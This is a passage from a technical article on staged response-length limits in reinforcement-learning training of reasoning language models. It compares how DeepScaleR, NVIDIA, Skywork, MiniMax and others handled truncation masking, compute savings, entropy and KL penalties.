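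NVIDIA also tested both versions of the last stage at 64k, which allows a check on Agentica's explanation. Raising the evaluation limit from 32k to 64k increased the AIME 2025 score from 62.3% to 64.5% with masking and from 63.5% to 64.8% without it. The model trained with masking gained slightly more from the higher limit on three of the four tests but scored lower at 64k on all four. Most of the differences are small. NVIDIA estimates the standard deviation of its AIME 2024 scores at 0.7 points, so the 0.6-point gap on that test at 64k could easily be chance. The largest gap was on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, where the model scored 45.7% with masking and 48.7% without. At least in this case, a model trained without masking in the final stage could still make use of more tokens than its training limit.

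NVIDIA and Skywork disagree about the 8k stage, though both tested their models at 32k. They used different starting models and data, and NVIDIA filled its first stage with relatively easy questions, so either team's result could be specific to its setup. NVIDIA also does not specify whether truncated responses stayed in the group average. Skywork's models recovered in the next stage without masking, so a benefit at the end of the 8k stage may not last.

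*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which compared common training techniques on Qwen3-8B models, found that masking helped substantially at 8k and much less at 20k, a trend similar to NVIDIA's. The paper's explanation is that many of the responses truncated at 8k contained extended but reasonable work, while a larger share of those truncated at 20k were repeating themselves or failing to stop. Masking at 20k therefore mostly removed examples from which the model had little to learn.

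In that study, masking also lowered the share of truncated responses that were stuck in repetition. The researchers conclude that the model got better at recognizing when to stop. But the share was measured only among truncated responses, so it could also have fallen because more sound but long responses were running over the limit.

*rStar2-Agent* (2025), which trains a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python code, reports the opposite effect on truncation. When the developers masked truncated responses, performance did not improve and the truncation rate rose. They suspect that many of the long responses were repetitive and that the model kept producing them because they were not penalized. When they scored truncated responses as failures, the rate exceeded 10% several times in the first stage but came back down each time.

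The limit was 8k here too, but the average response started at only about 1k tokens and settled at around 4k. A response that reaches 8k from such a model is far longer than usual and more likely to have gone wrong. The models from Skywork and NVIDIA had already learned to write long chains of thought, so an 8k limit cut off some of their ordinary reasoning. The gap between *T* and the length of a typical correct response is therefore a better guide to whether to mask truncated responses than *T* alone.

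*VL Norm* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle called CountDown and found that neither of DAPO's methods helped. Masking produced the longest responses, and the soft penalty produced the shortest, which the researchers believe limited the model's exploration.

### Useful reasoning, repetition or a problem beyond the model

Each rule suits responses that run long for a different reason. Scoring a truncated response as wrong works well for repetition, because the model should learn to avoid it whatever the limit. It is also reasonable when the developer wants short answers and accepts losing some long ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues cut the length of reasoning by about 70% without losing accuracy by combining plain truncation with changes to the training algorithm. The rule is harder to justify when *T* is only a temporary way to save compute and the truncated responses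 contain reasoning that the developer will want later.

The assumption behind masking is that truncation gives no reliable evidence about a response's quality. This is most plausible when *T* is tight and many truncated responses would have been correct with more room. The earlier measurements on gpt-oss-120b show that such responses can be common even at 16k. Developers can check their own model by raising the limit and resampling the problems where truncation is frequent.

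Neither longer nor shorter responses help when a problem is beyond the model's ability. If every response in the group fails and truncated ones are scored as wrong, all of them get the same reward and the model learns nothing. The soft penalty would still favor shorter failures, but DAPO avoids this by discarding groups without a correct answer. If one or two responses succeed, masking spares truncated responses the penalty for a wrong answer, while finished wrong responses still receive it. A model is therefore most likely to learn to exceed the limit on hard problems.

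In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to separate useful reasoning from repetition. Their method for coding models masks a truncated response only if its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, and then only with a set probability. A masked response still counts towards the group average. Masking all truncated responses made accuracy rise quickly and then decline, while masking only some of them was more stable and ended with higher accuracy. Masking 30% was enough to make responses lengthen about as fast as masking all of them did.

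They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at 4k with this method and a different sampling temperature. It scored 23.3% on LiveCodeBench at an evaluation limit of 4k and 24.0% at 8k. Plain GRPO and DAPO scored 19.3% and 20.4% at both limits. The higher score at 4k is thus stronger evidence for the method than the small gain from 4k to 8k, though the change in temperature may have contributed to both.

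Automatic checks for repetition are also unreliable. As written, the test used by Li and colleagues catches an exact loop only if the loop's length divides evenly into 128, so a 50-token passage repeated over and over would pass as useful reasoning. Stricter checks can flag useful reasoning as repetition. *rStar2-Agent* reports that selecting fewer correct responses with repeated phrases for training hurt the model's scores. Some of the flagged responses contained two similar pieces of code with different inputs, which the model had run to verify its result.

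Forcing an answer assumes that the model has already done most of the necessary reasoning. When Zavidnyi and colleagues forced answers from Qwen3.5-4B at a 4k-token limit, before any further training, accuracy rose by 56.2 points on GPQA but by only 8.9 on AIME. On GPQA, the model had often reasoned enough to answer but kept going, although guessing also helps because the test is multiple-choice. On AIME, 4k tokens were rarely enough. If forced answers are rewarded during training, the model can also earn the reward without learning to stop by itself. In their ablation, the method did not produce the usual gain at the training limit.

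*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) avoids part of the problem by putting several problems into one prompt. The model answers them in order, and every correct answer completed before the cut-off earns credit. If a response to *N* problems contains *C* correct answers, its advantage before any further scaling is

$$a = \frac{C - \bar{C}}{N}$$

where *C̄* is the average for the group. For example, suppose four responses to three problems are all truncated after 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers. Their advantages are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0, so the model can still learn from the comparison. Masking every truncated response would throw this information away. The paper recommends tracking the share of groups whose accuracy rewards differ, because neither the truncation rate nor the average reward shows how much the model can learn from a batch.

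## The short first stage: lower cost and shorter reasoning

A short first stage reduces the compute needed for each training step and pushes the model to reason in fewer tokens. DeepScaleR is the best-known example of both effects. The same Berkeley team released DeepCoder a few months later.

### The DeepScaleR run

Luo, Tan and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, which DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They trained it on about 40,000 problems with known answers, taken from the AIME exams of 1984 to 2023, the AMC contests that lead up to AIME, and two existing collections, Omni-MATH and Still. They removed duplicates, problems that overlapped with the tests, and problems whose answers a simple program could not check.

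The length limit *T* was 8k until step 1,040, 16k until step 1,520 and 24k from then on. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *FASTCURL* that the whole run took about 1,750 steps of 128 problems each, using 8 GPUs in the first stage, 16 in the second and 32 in the third. The 8k stage therefore took about 60% of the steps.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, above the 40.0% scored by o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. The average over five mathematics tests rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. The model card for *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, a later model from the same team, Agentica, lists AIME scores of 33%, 38% and 43% after the three stages, so the first stage contributed about 4 of the 14 points. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, repeated the schedule with the same starting model and data and reached 40.5%, which is lower than the original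 result by less than one AIME problem.

The scores for the separate stages are harder to interpret because the card doesn't list their test limits. When Mu and colleagues trained the same model with an 8k limit, it scored 32.0% with a test limit of 8k tokens and 36.4% with 32k. If Agentica tested each stage at its own training limit, part of the rise from 33% to 38% came from the longer test limit rather than further training.

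### Where the eighteenfold saving came from

The run took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours and cost about $4,500. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's experiments on a model of this size, with about 8,000 steps at 32k tokens or more, would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours. Their run used about one-eighteenth of that, a saving they credit to both the distilled starting model and the staged schedule.

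The two budgets differ in the number of steps as well as in the cost of each step. Dividing hours by steps gives 8.75 GPU hours per step for the estimate and 2.17 for DeepScaleR, so the saving splits into two factors:

$$\frac{70{,}000}{3{,}800} \approx \frac{8{,}000}{1{,}750}\times\frac{8.75}{2.17} \approx 4.6\times 4.0$$

The factor of 4.6 comes from running fewer steps, and the starting model probably explains more of it than the short limit does. The distilled model already solved 28.8% of AIME problems, so it had less left to learn from reinforcement learning. The 3,800 hours also exclude the training of DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs were used to train the starting model. Even with the same starting model, the number of steps depends on the training recipe. Song and colleagues reached the same 43.1% in about 860 steps, using a schedule that began with problems with short prompts.

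Staging could plausibly explain most of the factor of 4.0 in compute per step. DeepScaleR's limit averaged about 12.3k tokens over all 1,750 steps, and a constant limit of 32k would have been 2.6 times as high. Staging therefore reduces the average compute per step by a factor of 2.6 if compute grows in proportion to the limit, or 5.6 if it grows with the square of the limit. These estimates are rough because many responses end well before the limit and the two budgets may assume different numbers of rollouts per step.

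A constant limit of 24k, where DeepScaleR ended, is a fairer baseline. With it, the same calculation gives a factor between 2.0 and 3.1. Staging alone therefore probably cut the run's compute by a factor of two or three, and most of the eighteenfold figure reflects other choices. The 70,000 hours are also an estimate for copying DeepSeek's procedure, and the distilled model might have reached 43% at full length with far fewer. Measuring the saving properly requires a full-length run from the same starting model, and Skywork and NVIDIA later made this comparison.

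### The case for starting at 8k

The DeepScaleR team had reasons besides cost for the low limit. According to Mu and colleagues, the team had observed that most overlong responses were wrong or repeated themselves endlessly. Training at full length from the start would have spent much of the compute on these responses. Song and colleagues add that the 8k limit was meant to encourage the model to use its tokens more efficiently. The limit initially cut off more than 40% of responses.

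*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also found that longer responses were more often wrong on six mathematics tests, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, partly because the limit cut them off, but the error rate also rose with length among responses that were not cut off.

However, the difficulty of a problem may cause both the long reasoning and the error. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also found longer reasoning on questions that models got wrong, and suggests that these questions were more complex. On problems beyond their ability, models sometimes wrote less than a correct answer needed. A short limit could make that mistake more common.

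Even if most long responses are wrong, many correct responses may be long. In Mu and colleagues' tests, before any further training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% on AIME 2024 with a 32k-token limit and 19.2% with an 8k limit, so a third of its correct answers depended on more than 8k tokens. On AMC 2023, which is easier, the share was about a sixth. Correct answers that long were probably less common on the training problems, which the model solved more often than AIME problems.

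### A dip in accuracy and a recovery

For NVIDIA's first AceReason-Nemotron model, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on about 49,000 mathematics problems. During the 8k stage, the model shortened its reasoning to fit the limit, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell below its starting level. Accuracy recovered after roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps. By the end of the stage, the model scored about 55%, almost exactly where it had started, and its training responses averaged about 4k tokens.

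NVIDIA's dip helps to interpret the early fall in the accuracy of Skywork's finished responses, which could have come from a change in which problems the model finished. NVIDIA tested on a fixed set of problems and allowed 32,768 tokens per response, so neither the mix of problems nor truncation is likely to explain its dip, and its model probably became worse at solving the problems for a while.

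The choice of data may have made the dip deeper. Chen and colleagues removed problems that DeepSeek-R1 could answer in fewer than 2,000 tokens and kept only some of those that took it 2,000 to 4,000. The remaining problems tended to need long reasoning, and an 8k limit hurts performance most on such problems.

Early results alone can suggest that a short stage does not work for larger models. Chen and colleagues mention that the Light-R1 team had reported this problem, because accuracy initially fell at 8k. Chen's team was surprised by how much their own model improved once they raised the limit to 16k.

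The smaller DeepScaleR model followed a different course. *SIRI* (2025), which proposes a schedule that alternates between short and long limits, points out that DeepScaleR's accuracy rose during the 8k stage even as its responses became much shorter. Mu and colleagues provide the closest comparison between the two sizes. They trained both distilled models at 8k on DeepScaleR's data until performance levelled off, then tested them on AIME 2024 at two evaluation limits:

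| Model | Evaluation limit | Before the 8k stage | After the 8k stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8k | 19.2% | 32.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 32k | 28.8% | 36.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8k | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 32k | 55.3% | 54.4% |

Both models gained more than 12 points when the test allowed only 8k tokens. With 32k, the smaller model still gained 7.6 points, but the larger one gained nothing. On AIME, the first stage seems to have taught the 7-billion-parameter model to use fewer tokens on problems it could already solve. NVIDIA and Skywork found the same effect when they trained from that starting model, which makes this one of the better-supported results about short stages.

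The larger model did improve on some other tests with 32k tokens allowed, gaining 6.4 points on GPQA and 11.6 on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The stage therefore did more than shorten the model's reasoning, although some of the gain on multiple-choice tests may come from stating answers in the expected form.

### From 12.5k tokens to 5.4k

He, Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on AIME 2024 with an evaluation limit of 32k tokens. Its average response fell 57%, from about 12.5k tokens before training to 5.4k after the 8k stage, while accuracy stayed about the same. The evaluation limit was four times the training limit, so the model had learned to write shorter responses even when it had room for longer ones.

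The new average was also well below 8k, which fits the earlier point that a limit puts pressure on lengths below *T*.

Shorter responses save compute after the stage as well as during it. A user of the model at this point would pay for fewer than half as many tokens per answer. The next training stage also starts with short responses, so its early steps use less compute than one would expect from the higher limit. He, Liu and colleagues report that part of their saving came from the first steps after they raised *T* to 16k.

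### Repetition, redundant checking or useful exploration

If a model's responses can become 57% shorter without losing accuracy, much of the removed text was probably not helping. Repetition could account for a large part of it, because a few looping responses raise the average length a lot. Suppose a fifth of responses loop until they reach 32k tokens and the rest average 7.6k. The overall average is then about 12.5k. If the looping responses shrank to the length of the others, the average would fall to 7.6k with no change to useful reasoning.

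NVIDIA's model must have lost some useful reasoning along with the repetition, because its accuracy fell before it recovered. Removing loops alone should not make a model less accurate.

Redundant checking is another candidate. Song and colleagues examined long responses from reasoning models and found that some came from hard problems that need extended reasoning, while others came from problems that state many conditions, each of which the model checks repeatedly. To separate the two kinds of problems with little effort, they divided DeepScaleR's training problems by prompt length, assuming that long prompts contain more conditions.

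They then trained one model on the short prompts, one on the long prompts and one on both, all at 8k. The three models differed in truncation, response length and reward as they had expected. In their main run, which started with short prompts, the truncation rate fell to about 10% by step 160. These results support the link between long prompts and long responses, but do not show that the additional text was redundant, because a problem with more conditions may also be harder.

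The clearest sign that a short stage can remove useful reasoning comes from an experiment by Mu and colleagues on what models learn from successes and failures. They calculated advantages in the usual way, but then updated the model only on responses with a positive advantage or only on those with a negative one. At an 8k limit, the first group consists of correct answers that fit, and the second contains wrong answers and truncated responses. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 were:

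| Responses used in the update | Evaluation limit of 8k | Evaluation limit of 32k |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.3% | 55.3% |
| Both | 51.7% | 54.4% |
| Failures only | 51.0% | 54.9% |
| Successes only | 47.9% | 49.2% |

Training only on successes lowered the model's score at 32k by six points. The model had learned to write more responses like the ones that already fit within 8k, and those apparently lacked something that harder problems require, such as a check or a second approach. Training only on failures improved its score at 8k without any clear loss at 32k. This is somewhat surprising, since penalizing truncated responses also penalizes sound reasoning that didn't fit within the limit. One possible explanation is that a penalty discourages a particular long response without specifying a short one to replace it, which leaves the model freer to explore.

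The smaller model showed no such loss, perhaps because its long reasoning was less useful to begin with. It scored 34.0% at 32k after training on successes alone and 35.0% after training on failures alone, both well above its starting score of 28.8%.

A stable average can also hide losses on particular problems. The AIME score could stay the same if a model became more reliable on problems of medium difficulty but lost its few successes on the hardest ones. This is a realistic concern because GRPO gets no training signal at 8k from a problem whose solutions never fit within that limit.

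*SIRI* takes a more favourable view, arguing that DeepScaleR's model learned to express the key steps of its reasoning in fewer tokens, which left room for exploration once the limit rose to 16k. The paper infers this from how accuracy and length moved together and does not test it directly. It also argues that a compression stage must last long enough for the model to recover from the initial drop in accuracy, or the next stage will begin with a weaker model. For a model like NVIDIA's, this means at least 1,000 steps in which accuracy does not improve on the starting point, which offsets some of the compute saved on each step.

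### How much of the shortening lasts

Responses regain some of their length when the limit rises. In *MiroMind-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 1,200 steps with a 16k-token limit, then raised the limit to 32k. The average training response shortened to between 8k and 9k tokens in the first stage and grew past 13k in the second. Responses from NVIDIA's model grew from about 4k to 6.5k tokens within 500 steps of the change from an 8k to a 16k limit.

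Accuracy rose in both cases, so the new text was not just the old padding. But *SIRI* warns that redundant reasoning may return along with useful reasoning, and average lengths don't distinguish between the two.

MiroMind's 32-billion-parameter model may show that responses can stay short even when the length limit is raised more than once. Li, Xiao and colleagues trained it with limits of 16k, 32k and finally 48k tokens, and compared it with Skywork AI's earlier Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview. The MiroMind model gave clearly shorter responses on AIME 2024 and 2025, both overall and among correct answers alone. It was also more accurate at evaluation limits from 4k to 16k. When longer responses were allowed, the two models scored about the same on AIME 2024 (77.5% for MiroMind and 77.1% for Skywork), but Skywork scored higher on AIME 2025 (68.2% to 65.6%).

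However, this comparison provides little evidence about staging. He, Liu and colleagues write that they used several stages for all their released models, so Skywork's model was probably trained in stages too. The models' training data also differed, since Skywork mixed code with mathematics and MiroMind used only mathematics.

Li, Xiao and colleagues give two further reasons for the shorter responses. The first is a repetition penalty, which subtracts from the reward the share of the response taken up by detected loops, so a response that spends its last 60% repeating itself loses 0.6. The second is a more accurate answer checker. The standard checker marked some correct answers as wrong because it mishandled units, percentages and small rounding differences. A model trained on such rewards may learn to treat valid solutions as wrong and add needless steps. Either change could shorten responses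 without any length limit.

It is also unclear how strongly the 16k limit pushed MiroMind's smaller model to write shorter responses. Li, Xiao and colleagues write in one place that responses over the limit get zero reward, and in another that they discarded such responses in the first stage. In Skywork's experiments, excluding truncated responses made truncation more common. If MiroMind did the same, the repetition penalty probably caused much of the shortening.

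Measuring how much of the shortening lasts requires comparing the same model on the same test before the first stage and after the last. The available data on DeepScaleR come closest to this comparison. Mu and colleagues found that the finished model's responses on AIME 2024 averaged about 9.6k tokens, with 32k allowed. He, Liu and colleagues report an average of more than 10k for the family of distilled models it was trained from. The finished model's responses were therefore probably somewhat shorter than those of its starting point, even though the final stage allowed 24k tokens and its AIME score was 14 points higher. The family average includes larger models, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

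## Raising the limit: when to switch, how far to go and what breaks

### When to end a stage

The usual rule is to raise the limit when accuracy stops improving. He and colleagues at Skywork followed it for all their models, and *R-HORIZON* (2025), a study of how models handle chains of linked problems, copied their recipe. *POLARIS* (An, Xie and colleagues), a recipe from the University of Hong Kong, ByteDance and Fudan University, uses the same rule. The number of steps per stage varied a lot, and three of the four runs below spent the fewest steps at the highest limit, where each step takes the most compute.

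| Run | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 8k, 740 steps | 16k, 1,000 steps | 32k, 420 steps |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 16k, 660 steps | 32k, 660 steps | none |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 16k, 760 steps | 24k, 240 steps | none |
| *R-HORIZON* | 8k, 600 steps | 16k, 800 steps | 32k, 280 steps |

A plateau is hard to identify on AIME 2024, where Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA put the standard error of a score at 1.8 points with 16 samples per problem. The rule can also fail in a short first stage. At an 8k limit, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy may only dip and return to its starting level, so a developer waiting for a rise and then a plateau could wait indefinitely.

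The truncation rate can also help in deciding when to raise the limit. It usually falls early in a stage, as the model adapts to the limit. If it later rises while accuracy is still improving, longer responses are probably earning more reward, and the limit has begun to cut off useful work. If it rises while accuracy is flat, repetition is a more likely cause, and a higher limit would mostly let the model repeat itself for longer.

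*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a 456-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes two signals for switching. One is that the 99th percentile of response length is approaching *T*. When the two are equal, about one response in a hundred reaches the limit, so MiniMax switches at a truncation rate of around 1%. The other signal is that perplexity on the model's own responses has converged. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each token as it writes:

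$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Stable perplexity suggests the model's writing has settled at the current length. Both signals come from the training rollouts, so they require no separate test.

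### The move from 8k to 16k

Accuracy can rise quickly after a switch. NVIDIA raised the limit for AceReason-Nemotron-7B from 8k to 16k tokens, and over the next 500 steps the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% while its average response grew to about 6.5k tokens. Accuracy and response length then levelled off. The evaluation limit stayed the same, so the gain came from training. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model also began to improve and write longer responses as soon as its limit rose to 16k.

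The average response, at 6.5k tokens, was short enough for the old limit, but some responses were too long for it. Correct answers of between 8k and 16k tokens now earned a reward, and shorter ones could grow with less risk of exceeding the limit.

Chen and colleagues report similar trends at 24k and 32k. Their scores at different points in training were:

| Point in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
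|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.5% | 39.0% |
| After mathematics at 8k and 16k | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| After mathematics at 24k | 65.9% | 52.5% |
| After code at 24k and 32k | 66.9% | 51.7% |
| Final model, after mathematics at 32k | 69.0% | 53.6% |

On AIME 2025, the model made more than three quarters of its total gain by the end of the 16k stage. On AIME 2024, the later stages added about as much as the first two. But NVIDIA also switched to harder problems at 24k, which explains much of the later improvement.

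### MiniMax-M1's extension from 40k to 80k

MiniMax trained its model with a limit of 40k tokens and then raised the limit to 80k. Long responses take unusually little compute for this model because seven of every eight layers use "lightning attention", whose compute grows linearly with length instead of quadratically. At 100k tokens, the model needs about a quarter of the compute that DeepSeek-R1 does.

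The limit went up in steps of 8k, through 48k, 56k, 64k and 72k. The first step raised it by 20%, much less than the doubling from 8k to 16k. MiniMax also used the 40k model to prepare new training data, removing problems the model solved easily and favoring difficult mathematics and code. It cut back on synthetic reasoning problems because the responses to them became repetitive and destabilized training.

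Even with these precautions, the later parts of the model's responses became incoherent or garbled late in training at each limit, and perplexity rose at the same time. MiniMax calls this "pattern collapse." It attributes this to wrong responses lengthening much faster than correct ones and reaching the limit first, which concentrated penalties in the later parts of responses.

Suppose a group has four correct responses of 20k tokens and four failures that run to a limit of 48k. Each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. Encouragement and penalty balance over the first 20k tokens, but only the failures continue past that point, so every token from there to 48k is penalized. A penalty makes the tokens that the model wrote less likely, which raises the total probability of the alternatives, sensible or not. Since no correct response extends that far, the update contains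 no example of good text at those positions. This would explain why the model drifted into gibberish instead of better reasoning.

MiniMax traces the imbalance to how GRPO normalizes advantages and to token averaging. In the example, the failures contain 192k tokens and the correct responses 80k, so token averaging gives the failures 2.4 times as much weight.

To keep loops from filling the window, MiniMax stops a response once 3,000 consecutive tokens have each had a probability above 0.99. Simple text matching misses loops that vary slightly, but token probabilities rise sharply in any loop. The rule cannot detect garbled text, which came with higher perplexity, because a passage that triggers the rule has a perplexity of at most about 1.01. It can help only by removing one source of very long failures.

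MiniMax also changed its loss to combine averaging within each response with token-level normalization. Averaging only within responses would give both sides of the example equal weight. The text beyond 20k would still receive only penalties, but weaker ones.

The last remedy was to make updates smaller by lowering two caps, one on the overall size of each update and one on the weight of each token in CISPO, the algorithm MiniMax uses in place of GRPO. GRPO's clipping rule can drop a token from an update if its probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. MiniMax had found that this removed rare words such as "Wait" and "Recheck". CISPO keeps every token and limits its weight instead. MiniMax doesn't report separate results for the three remedies, so it is unclear which mattered most.

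The company released both models and tested each with its own limit:

| Test | 40k model | 80k model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| OpenAI-MRCR (finding details in 128k tokens of text) | 76.1% | 73.4% |
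| TAU-bench, airline (customer service with tools) | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| TAU-bench, retail | 67.8% | 63.5% |

Doubling the limit from 40k to 80k tokens brought modest gains in mathematics and code, each smaller than the value of one AIME problem, and a larger gain on logic puzzles. The 80k model did worse at finding details in long documents and at retail customer service. The higher training limit may not explain all of the gains, because the 80k model also had more training, harder problems and twice as many tokens during the test. Average responses on AIME and LiveCodeBench passed 20k tokens during training, only about half the original limit, so the higher limit probably made little difference to most responses.

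### Harder problems and larger groups

Developers often change the training problems along with the limit, because as the model improves, it can learn nothing more from a growing share of them. At the start of each stage, Skywork discards the problems that the model always solved in the previous stage. An and colleagues drop problems that the model solves in more than 90% of attempts.

NVIDIA tested how much this matters. Before the 24k stage, Chen and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 16 times. They then trained it at 24k on four sets of problems:

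| Training problems | Number | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the stage | none | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| All | 49,000 | 63.3% | 51.1% |
| Solved at most 14 times | 10,000 | 64.4% | 50.8% |
| Solved at most 10 times | 4,600 | 65.3% | 51.9% |
| Solved at most 6 times | 2,200 | 65.9% | 52.5% |

With the full set of problems, training at 24k gained only about one point on each test. Restricting the set to the hardest problems added another 2.6 points on AIME 2024 and 1.4 on AIME 2025. The model had solved about four fifths of the original problems in at least 15 of 16 attempts, so most of each batch provided little training signal.

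An and colleagues found that strict filtering could also do harm. They trained a model of the same size on DeepScaleR's 40,000 problems. Removing the problems it solved in all eight attempts improved results, but removing those it solved more than four times hindered training. They filtered before any training, while NVIDIA filtered after two stages. NVIDIA had also discarded problems that DeepSeek-R1 could not solve, many of which contained errors, so its hard set probably had fewer impossible problems.

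Skywork's rule at a switch keeps problems that the model always fails, some of which may become solvable with more tokens. Its screening before training removed problems that the model always failed, but the model had 32k tokens for each attempt.

Larger groups are more useful on harder problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in a group of *G* rollouts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, this is 34% with 8 rollouts, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. NVIDIA used 8 rollouts per problem at 8k and 16 in the later stages of mathematics training. Skywork doubled the group size from 16 to 32 in the second stage of training for two models, while cutting the number of problems per step from 256 to 160. It used groups of 64 for the last 80 steps of training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B.

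Extra rollouts can also be a good use of hardware when responses are long. He et al. found that going from 32 to 256 GPUs cut the time to generate 1,024 responses only from 375 to 205 seconds, because the batch isn't finished until its longest response is. They recommend using additional GPUs to generate more rollouts in about the same time. In their tests, both larger groups and larger batches led to higher accuracy in similar training time.

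POLARIS kept groups at eight responses to save compute and handled hard problems differently. If all eight responses fail but the model solved the problem in an earlier pass through the data, the system can replace one failure with the stored correct response. The group then has a correct response to compare with the failures, although an older version of the model wrote it.

### Sampling temperature and entropy

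Reinforcement learning makes rewarded phrasings more likely, so a model's responses tend to become more alike over a long run. Researchers track this with entropy, the randomness of the model's choice at each token. If *π*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{v}\pi(v)\log\pi(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. If entropy falls close to zero early in training, known as entropy collapse, the rollouts in a group may nearly all be the same. GRPO then has few differences to learn from, and the model will not explore the extra length that a higher limit allows.

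One remedy is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common in the rollouts. An and colleagues raise it after each stage by enough to restore the earlier diversity, which they measure as the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across responses. They went from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.1 for their 7-billion-parameter model, and from 1.4 to 1.45 and then 1.5 for their 4-billion-parameter model, and report better results than with a constant temperature. The right values depend on the model, and the margin for error is small. Before this training, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, collapsed at temperatures above about 1.55.

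Skywork used a constant temperature of 1.0. In a comparison at a 16k limit, the model learned more slowly at a temperature of 0.6. Entropy at 0.6 started very low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and progress then stalled.

A developer can also add a reward for entropy, but its weight is hard to choose. He et al. tried five fixed weights when they trained the model from their 8k stage at 16k. With the smallest, 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero. With the other four, from 0.0005 to 0.01, entropy eventually shot up and the model broke down. In another test, the same weight made entropy fall steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rise on another. A weight that works in one stage may therefore fail in the next if the developer also changes the problems.

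Skywork's solution adjusts the weight of the entropy bonus automatically, using a target entropy of 0.2. The weight rises by 0.005 after each step in which entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount when entropy is above it. The bonus applies only when entropy is at or below the target. This kept the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B at around 0.2 or higher through all its stages, while accuracy rose steadily.

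The number of weight updates per batch also matters. Chen and colleagues saw entropy collapse within about 100 steps when they made two or four updates from each batch of rollouts, but not when they made one. Skywork found the same pattern, with better final accuracy from a single update. In Skywork's test with four updates, raising the upper clipping bound from 0.2 to 0.25 or 0.265 prevented the collapse and improved accuracy. At 0.28, the value recommended in *DAPO*, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve.

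### The KL penalty and resets of the reference model

The KL penalty can also hold a model back after a switch. With *π*_θ for the model, *π*_ref for its reference copy and β for the strength of the penalty, the training objective is

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Skywork trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 8k with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) that kept it close to the original distilled model, the reference. It then continued training at 16k, once with the penalty and once without. With the penalty, the model moved rapidly back towards the reference, and its AIME 2024 score barely improved. Skywork therefore left the penalty out of every stage for its released models.

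The switch to 16k may have made this worse. At 8k, returning to the original model's long responses would have lowered the model's reward, because many would have been cut off. At 16k, more of them fit, so the reward did less to counteract the penalty.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), by contrast, reports that the penalty maintained entropy better than DAPO's techniques and a higher temperature did. It agrees that the penalty can come to dominate training as the model moves away from its reference. To prevent this, it occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimizer, which calculates the weight updates. Immediately after a reset, the two models are identical, so the penalty has no effect. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, credits this method to ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) and says that standard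 training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

These findings are compatible because Skywork compared a penalty that used a fixed reference against no penalty. Its result does not show that a penalty would still be harmful if the developer reset the reference at each switch.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty called CoKL, which compares the two models only on correct answers. For a checker that gives *r* = 1 to correct responses and 0 to others, it defines

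$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CoKL}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+} \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{+})$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the model's probability of answering correctly. An ordinary penalty also pulls the model back towards the reference's mistakes. Under CoKL, a model that becomes more accurate pays no penalty as long as it keeps the same mix of correct solutions. In principle, this could protect long correct solutions during a short stage, provided that the reference's responses were not cut off as well.

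### Diminishing returns at 32k and beyond

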